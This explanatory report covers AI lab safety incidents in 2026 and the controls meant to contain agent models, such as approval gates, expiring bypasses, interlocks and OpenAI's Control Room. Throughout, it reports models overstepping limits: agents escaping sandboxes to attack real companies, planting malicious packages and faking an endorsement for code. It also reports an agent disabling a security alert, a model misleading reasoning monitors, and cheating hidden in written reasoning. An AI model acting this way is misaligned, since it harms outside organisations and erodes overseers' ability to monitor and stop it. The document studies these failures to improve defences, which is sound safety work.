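Reviewing transcripts afterwards was a weak substitute for watching them live. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the end of July. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

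The three original incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those first reviewed. This rate is not a probability of failure on demand, because Anthropic selected runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet and did not establish how many were actually online. If only 600 of them had an open connection, the rate among those would be 1 in 100.

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the evidence clearer, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt might therefore have helped less than Anthropic implied in July, which strengthens the case for disconnecting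 the network.

The company tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents. A newer model's classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated misled them too.

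A monitor that relies on the model's account of its situation is not an independent check, just as a nurse's second check is not independent if a colleague has already said what to expect. The monitor would need its own evidence of whether the network connection was open, such as the network logs.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI made 122 test runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. UK AISI ran Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the developers' classifiers switched off. The runs began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

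The agents were supposed to break into a simulated company network, but they also had open internet access. OpenAI says nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it, which UK AISI considers a possible contributing cause. In effect, no mechanism or clear instruction limited the agents to the simulated network.

UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. This rate cannot be compared with the far lower one in Anthropic's review, because Anthropic did not know how many of its runs were online.

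In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created a second account that posed as another person and endorsed the code, but the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the change. According to the institute's report, as quoted by Willison, the institute knows of no resulting real-world harm.

This is the clearest success for human approval in any of these cases. An approval gate protected the maintainer. A stranger's change could not enter the project without the maintainer's consent, so doing nothing would also have kept the code out. The maintainer had no part in the test and no deadline that depended on it. The false endorsement was an attempt to supply a second opinion that was not independent, and it failed.

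However, one refusal is too little evidence to estimate a catch rate. Maintainers reject strangers' changes for many reasons, including poor quality. The maintainer could also examine the proposed code, whereas a supervisor at 17:30 has to judge what a model might do later. A laboratory also cannot count an unsuspecting outsider among its safeguards, even if that person happens to prevent the harm.

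UK AISI's staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. This was much faster than OpenAI's response in July, but the hour excludes any time between the first unsanctioned action and the discovery. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that a second independent testing organisation had also found such incidents, so the problem was not confined to one test or institution.

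### OpenAI's September incident

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and people were reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the affected run.

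OpenAI's research runs often lack the safeguards used in its products, so network restrictions, monitoring and human responders have to contain the models. In July, about eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the public internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. In September the network restrictions failed again, but monitoring and the human responders worked.

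Speed was only part of the improvement. The on-call staff in June had also received an alert and investigated it, but they let the run continue. After the July intrusion, OpenAI told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule may have helped in September, but one incident is not enough to show that it did.

Eighteen minutes is the time until a person looked, not necessarily until the agent stopped. A review after 18 minutes may prevent most of the harm from a model that works for hours towards a break-in, but it would come too late if an agent sent out a stolen password within seconds.

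### Comparing the controls

In the three incidents from July, much of the protection came from organisations and people outside the tests. Hugging Face was already replacing stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it, PyPI removed the malicious package, and the maintainer refused the code. None of them had agreed to act as a compensating control. A laboratory that counted these outcomes as evidence for its own arrangements would overestimate how safe those arrangements were.

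Like the accident inquiries, these cases are selected, so they cannot show how often either type of control fails. People rarely write reports about sealed tests that stay sealed, and they cannot report break-ins that nobody notices.

Most of the accounts also come from the organisations that ran the tests. The Uber crash is the exception, because the NTSB could examine the car's data, the operator's phone records and the company's practices. OpenAI had help from the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents. Claims about what a safeguard would have caught deserve particular caution, because the companies tested their own products against incidents they already understood.

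None of the cases is a documented test of a supervisor-approval gate, meaning software that refuses to start a model without its classifiers until an authorised person has recorded consent. OpenAI's staff decided whether to let tests continue or resume, and the maintainer decided whether to accept code. These decisions resemble the 17:30 approval in some respects, but they do not show how many unsafe tests a supervisor would refuse.

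| Case | Control | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Volvo's emergency braking | Engineered | Off during the test; avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations |
| Uber, 2018 | Lone operator watching the road | Administrative | Failed; she looked up about a second before the impact |
| OpenAI, June–July 2026 | Sandbox without direct internet access | Engineered | Failed; agents reached the internet before and after the rebuild |
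| OpenAI, 27 June | On-call staff's judgement after an alert | Administrative | The run continued |
| OpenAI, 7 July | Decision to resume after repairs | Administrative | Agents were online again within about a day |
| OpenAI, 19–20 July | Automatic alert followed by human response | Engineered and administrative | Stopped the test, six days after the intrusion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Sealed network | Engineered | Absent because of a misconfiguration |
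| Anthropic, 2026 | PyPI's automatic removal of malicious packages | Engineered, run by an outsider | Worked after about an hour; 15 systems had run the package |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Review of past transcripts | Administrative, with automated searches | Found the incidents days to months later |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Maintainer's consent to code changes | Approval gate, run by an outsider | Kept the malicious code out |
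| UK AISI, July 2026 | Staff response | Administrative | Contained the incident about an hour after discovery |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Restrictions on internet access | Engineered | Failed |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Monitoring followed by human review | Engineered and administrative | Flagged within 15 minutes, reviewed three minutes later; OpenAI stopped the run |

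## Approvals that a machine enforces and that expire

The supervisor in the 17:30 example makes her decision once. After that, somebody has to remember what she approved, who is responsible for it and when it ends, and people lose track of these details at shift changes and under deadlines. Software can record them instead, and can block the model from running when any are missing or out of date.

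### How someone changed Grok's prompt without review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said publicly that the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes.

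xAI required a review, but at least one person could change Grok's live prompt without one. For that person the review was only an approval rule, even if software enforced it for everyone else. xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which would amount to an approval gate. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team, but these measures catch a bad prompt only after it is live.

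xAI did not explain how the person got round the review. If there was no gate, the company had to build one. If there was a gate and the person had access rights that avoided it, a second gate would help little until xAI removed those rights. A laboratory can look for the same gap by listing every account that can start a model without its classifier, and trying to do so from each account without an approval.

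### Tying consent to one configuration and one deadline

An approval for "tests without the classifier" could cover any model, any network settings and any number of runs. A gate can instead tie the supervisor's approval to one test. When she approves it, the software computes a *hash* of the configuration file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The software computes the code again before each run and blocks the run if the two codes differ. The evening team then can't reuse her approval for another model or add an address to the permitted list.

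The hash covers only what is in the file. If the file doesn't mention the network cable, someone can plug the cable back in at 19:00 and the codes will still match. But if the file covers so much that correcting a typo cancels the approval, the supervisor will get a stream of trivial requests and may start approving them without checking them.

Automatic expiry deals with the forgotten bypass. In the earlier calculation, 1 four-hour bypass in 20 ran 84 hours over, which raised the average to 8.2 hours. If software restores it at 21:30 and fails to do so 1 time in 100, the average falls to

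4 + (1/20) × (1/100) × 84 = 4.04 hours.

Consent that expires works only if the bypass expires with it. If only the consent lapses, nobody can start another test, but other work on the same machine continues without the classifier.

A gate that checks approval only at launch allows a run that starts at 21:29 to continue all night. The Anthropic runs that broke into real companies each involved at least 10 hours of active work, so for tests like those the software has to keep checking while the model is running.

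Even if an approval expires, the second supervisor can still renew it carelessly at 21:30. The software can make this less likely by giving her an empty form and a new connection test instead of her colleague's answers.

### Acceptance by the incoming shift

At 18:00 the software could require a named member of the evening team to accept the bypass. It would show which safeguards are off, the supervisor's conditions and a recent connection test. If nobody accepted by 18:15, the test would pause, so people would notice a forgotten approval.

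The evening engineer can still click "accept" without reading, and he won't learn anything the day engineer failed to record, such as the model's attempt at 17:50 to reach an outside address. The software can make somebody take responsibility, but engineers can pass on a suspicion better by talking to each other.

### Two keys and a cap on bypasses

If switching off the classifier takes two key-holders, nobody can do it alone. In American missile crews, two officers must turn separate keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Requiring two people would stop a change like the one to Grok's prompt, provided that no single account can act as both.

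Requiring two keys prevents fewer honest mistakes if both people rely on the same information. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of errors would together miss 1 per cent. With high dependence, the second misses 55 per cent of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 5.5 per cent. The laboratory could reduce this dependence by giving the two people different questions to answer. The supervisor would decide whether the test justifies switching off the classifier, and a network engineer would release the second key only after testing the connection himself.

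A cap on simultaneous bypasses guards against a danger that can't be seen from any single request. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail on 1 demand in 10, so that all three fail together on 1 in 1,000. Bypassing one raises the rate of total failure to 1 in 100, and bypassing two raises it to 1 in 10. Someone who approves the second bypass without knowing about the first will think the rate is 1 in 100 when it is 1 in 10. A cap of one bypass per test would block that approval.

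Under a cap on open bypasses, each one counts the same, although losing the network seal may be far worse than losing one of two monitors. People may also keep a bypass open for fear of not getting another. Expiry helps because an unused bypass lapses and makes room for a new one.

### Emergency access

If a classifier starts rejecting every request at 3 a.m. and both key-holders are asleep, a strict gate keeps the service down. Engineers who expect this will keep an administrator's password within reach, which lets them bypass the gate at any time. *Break-glass access*, named after fire alarms behind glass, is an official alternative that lets an engineer act without prior approval. The software limits what the access covers, ends it after perhaps an hour, alerts other people at once and sends the case to an independent reviewer the next day.

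The later review can deter misuse and correct the procedure, but it can't undo what happened during the hour. Engineers can also start using emergency access routinely to avoid waiting. If a laboratory has one emergency a year but its engineers use emergency access every week, either the gate is too slow or they are counting too many situations as emergencies.

The access should be as narrow as the repair allows. For example, an engineer with a faulty classifier might get permission to restore yesterday's version, but not to run the model without a classifier. The 17:30 test would never qualify for access, because postponing it until the morning would only cause a delay. Stopping a model should need no approval at any hour.

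### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI changed what its staff should do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Under the procedure it published in August 2026, the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

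The rule requires whoever wants to continue a run to show that nothing is wrong. The on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June would have found that hard, because agents had already taken control of the software service.

But the rule is an administrative control, because a team that is "expected" to pause might not. In August, OpenAI was still building the engineered control, which would end an evaluation if nobody answered the alert within a short time.

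The September incident, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot, showed how a partly automatic system can go wrong. A person responded to the alert within minutes, but according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the 30-minute limit. OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitoring system should have ended the run automatically. The response was much less successful than the first reports suggested. The confusion resembled a bad handover in which each team thinks the other is responsible for the bypass, with a program in place of one team. Stating in the alert whether and when the run would stop automatically would remove that confusion.

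### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. The job gets its own identification number from Control Room.
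3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model.
4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

A person or a monitoring program can withdraw the permission at any time, and the model then stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of checking each request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

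Control Room combines an approval gate with an interlock. It ties permission to one job and keeps checking after the job starts. It also stops work by default, because the engines reject all requests if Control Room itself fails. When OpenAI announced the system, this default already covered research on its most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days.

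The same mechanism could enforce the 21:30 deadline if permission lapsed then, but Raj does not mention safety cases expiring or having to be accepted again when shifts change. A job with a poor safety case would also keep its permission until a person or a monitor detected a problem.

Withdrawing permission stops the model but not everything it has started. CIOL notes that the research job may keep running. In July, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. Cutting off the model would have stopped new commands but left the script in place.

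It is less clear what happens now when nobody answers an alert. CIOL reports that a monitor can tell Control Room to stop a job, and NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can pause a job automatically while people investigate. Neither mechanism is the same as a timer that stops a job because nobody has responded. The timer covers cases in which the monitor's result is inconclusive and nobody is available to review it. None of these accounts reports that OpenAI has finished the timer.

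### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

OpenAI tested its improved monitoring by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July, and published the results with *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach external services, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

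Even if people had taken two and a half hours to act, as they did in September, they would have finished more than a day before the breach.

This result calls for caution, though, because OpenAI ran the test itself, nobody has published an independent validation, and the developers already knew what the agents had done. OpenAI acknowledges that its misalignment monitors were not active in the original evaluations, so the recordings show how agents behaved without them. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents continue to cheat while hiding it in their written reasoning. A replay of one incident also doesn't show how many false alarms responders would have had to handle that week.

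In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems about 76 hours later. If the alert came a little more than 30 hours before the breach, OpenAI must be counting the "escape" from a later step, probably on 9 July. An interlock that detected the first outside connection and ended the run would then have acted more than a day earlier than the monitor.

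### Stopping first and judging afterwards

The 30-minute rule lets a run continue while people decide whether to stop it. Other designs stop the run immediately and require a person to decide whether it restarts. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for long internal sessions that can pause the model and alert the user, who examines the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false. The pause lasts until someone acts, so if the user is away, the work is delayed but the model stays stopped. The restart is the weak point, because a user who has seen many false alarms may press "continue" without looking.

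After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its cybersecurity tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to break out of the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A lack of alerts from such a monitor is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the monitor may not be working. A Japanese summary by HeadTopics of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notices and disabled a security alert. An interlock that requires a regular signal from the monitor would stop the run if an agent disabled the monitor itself.

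### Anthropic's freeze and re-certification

Anthropic applied a form of expiry to a whole collection of approvals at once. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do with each environment that an automated check flagged, and problems were arising faster than the company could filter or fix them.

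In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every environment fixed by its owners to get a new certificate before entering another training run. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults that the earlier approvals had evidently missed, such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

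The freeze gave reviewers time but didn't make their judgement reliable. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Anthropic does not say whether software blocks uncertified environments or people have to keep them out.

In a separate pause in the summer, after the break-ins by its models became known, Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier for them. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments had to wait for a manual review and others for an improved classifier. These environments stayed off by default, so a delayed review held up training instead of letting a risky environment run unexamined.

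### The 17:30 test under three designs

Suppose the day engineer goes home at 18:00 without mentioning the test. At 19:00 someone on the evening team reconnects the network cable to install an update. At 21:30 six runs remain, and the report is due the next morning.

With an *approval rule*, the runs continue after 18:00 although nobody on the evening team has taken responsibility for them. After 19:00 they continue with an open connection. The consent expires at 21:30, but the launch command still works. The team can finish the six runs and plan to tell the supervisor in the morning, and the classifier stays off until someone remembers to turn it back on.

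With an *expiring gate* that checks consent before each run, no new run starts after 18:15. At 18:40 an evening engineer reads the conditions, accepts responsibility and restarts the test after a 25-minute delay. He now knows that the cable must stay unplugged, so he may stop his colleague from plugging it in at 19:00. If he is out of the room, the runs continue online because the gate does not detect the cable. At 21:30 the gate lets the current run finish, then restores the classifier and blocks further runs. The team phones a second supervisor, who knows about the deadline and may renew the approval within a minute, and the gate accepts her consent even if she has given it little thought.

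An *interlock with default to stop* also requires a valid approval and an acceptance by the evening team, but it checks both throughout each run, along with the network and the monitor. At 18:15 it ends the current run too. When someone plugs in the cable at 19:00, it stops the test within seconds, and the evening team learns about the condition that the day engineer forgot to mention. At 21:30 it halts the test and restores the classifier. A second supervisor can renew the approval, but the interlock will still block the test while a connection is open.

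The deadline then gives staff a reason to use the interlock's override key. If the update needs the cable for another hour, the quickest way to finish the report is to ask an administrator to switch off the network check. If the administrator can do this alone and without a time limit, the laboratory is again relying on an approval rule, now with two safeguards off instead of one. The override therefore needs the same protections as the original bypass, including a second key-holder and an expiry time.

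None of the three designs improves the supervisor's decision at 17:30. If she is in a hurry and approves a plan whose fictional target shares its name with a real company, all three accept her approval, but with the interlock, a sealed network keeps the model from reaching that company.

### What the stricter designs cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Moving to safer systems also takes time. In August, several training and evaluation jobs for OpenAI's Astra model were still waiting to move to environments that met the new security requirements.

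If most alerts are false, most automatic stops triggered by unanswered alerts will be needless. Suppose a laboratory gets 30 severe alerts a month, of which one is real, and its on-call staff fail to answer 10 per cent of the alerts in time. Automatic stops would then halt about three runs a month, 2.9 of them needlessly. If each needless stop loses six hours of work, the laboratory would lose about 17 hours a month. The stops would catch one real but unanswered alert every ten months, and over that time the needless ones would lose about 174 hours of work, or a little over a week.

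These figures are invented, but OpenAI's experience suggests that catching a real alert can be worth losing a week. The Tribune reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the September incident. If saved progress let a stopped run resume in half an hour, each real alert caught would mean losing 14.5 hours instead of 174, and engineers would have less reason to disable the mechanism.

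Stopping by default can hinder repairs. If Control Room fails, research jobs lose access to their models, including any that engineers would have used to find the fault. OpenAI limits the damage by keeping the system separate from the infrastructure that serves its customers. A laboratory should make sure its staff can repair the gate without the tools that the gate controls.

The stricter a gate is, the more people gain by avoiding it. CIOL reports that OpenAI continually searches for unauthorised inference engines, which could run models without Control Room's permission. OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. A laboratory that introduces a gate with expiring approvals should record both figures, along with every renewal and emergency override. If supervisors grant nearly every renewal within a minute, or overrides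 become more frequent before deadlines, people have probably started to treat approval as a formality.
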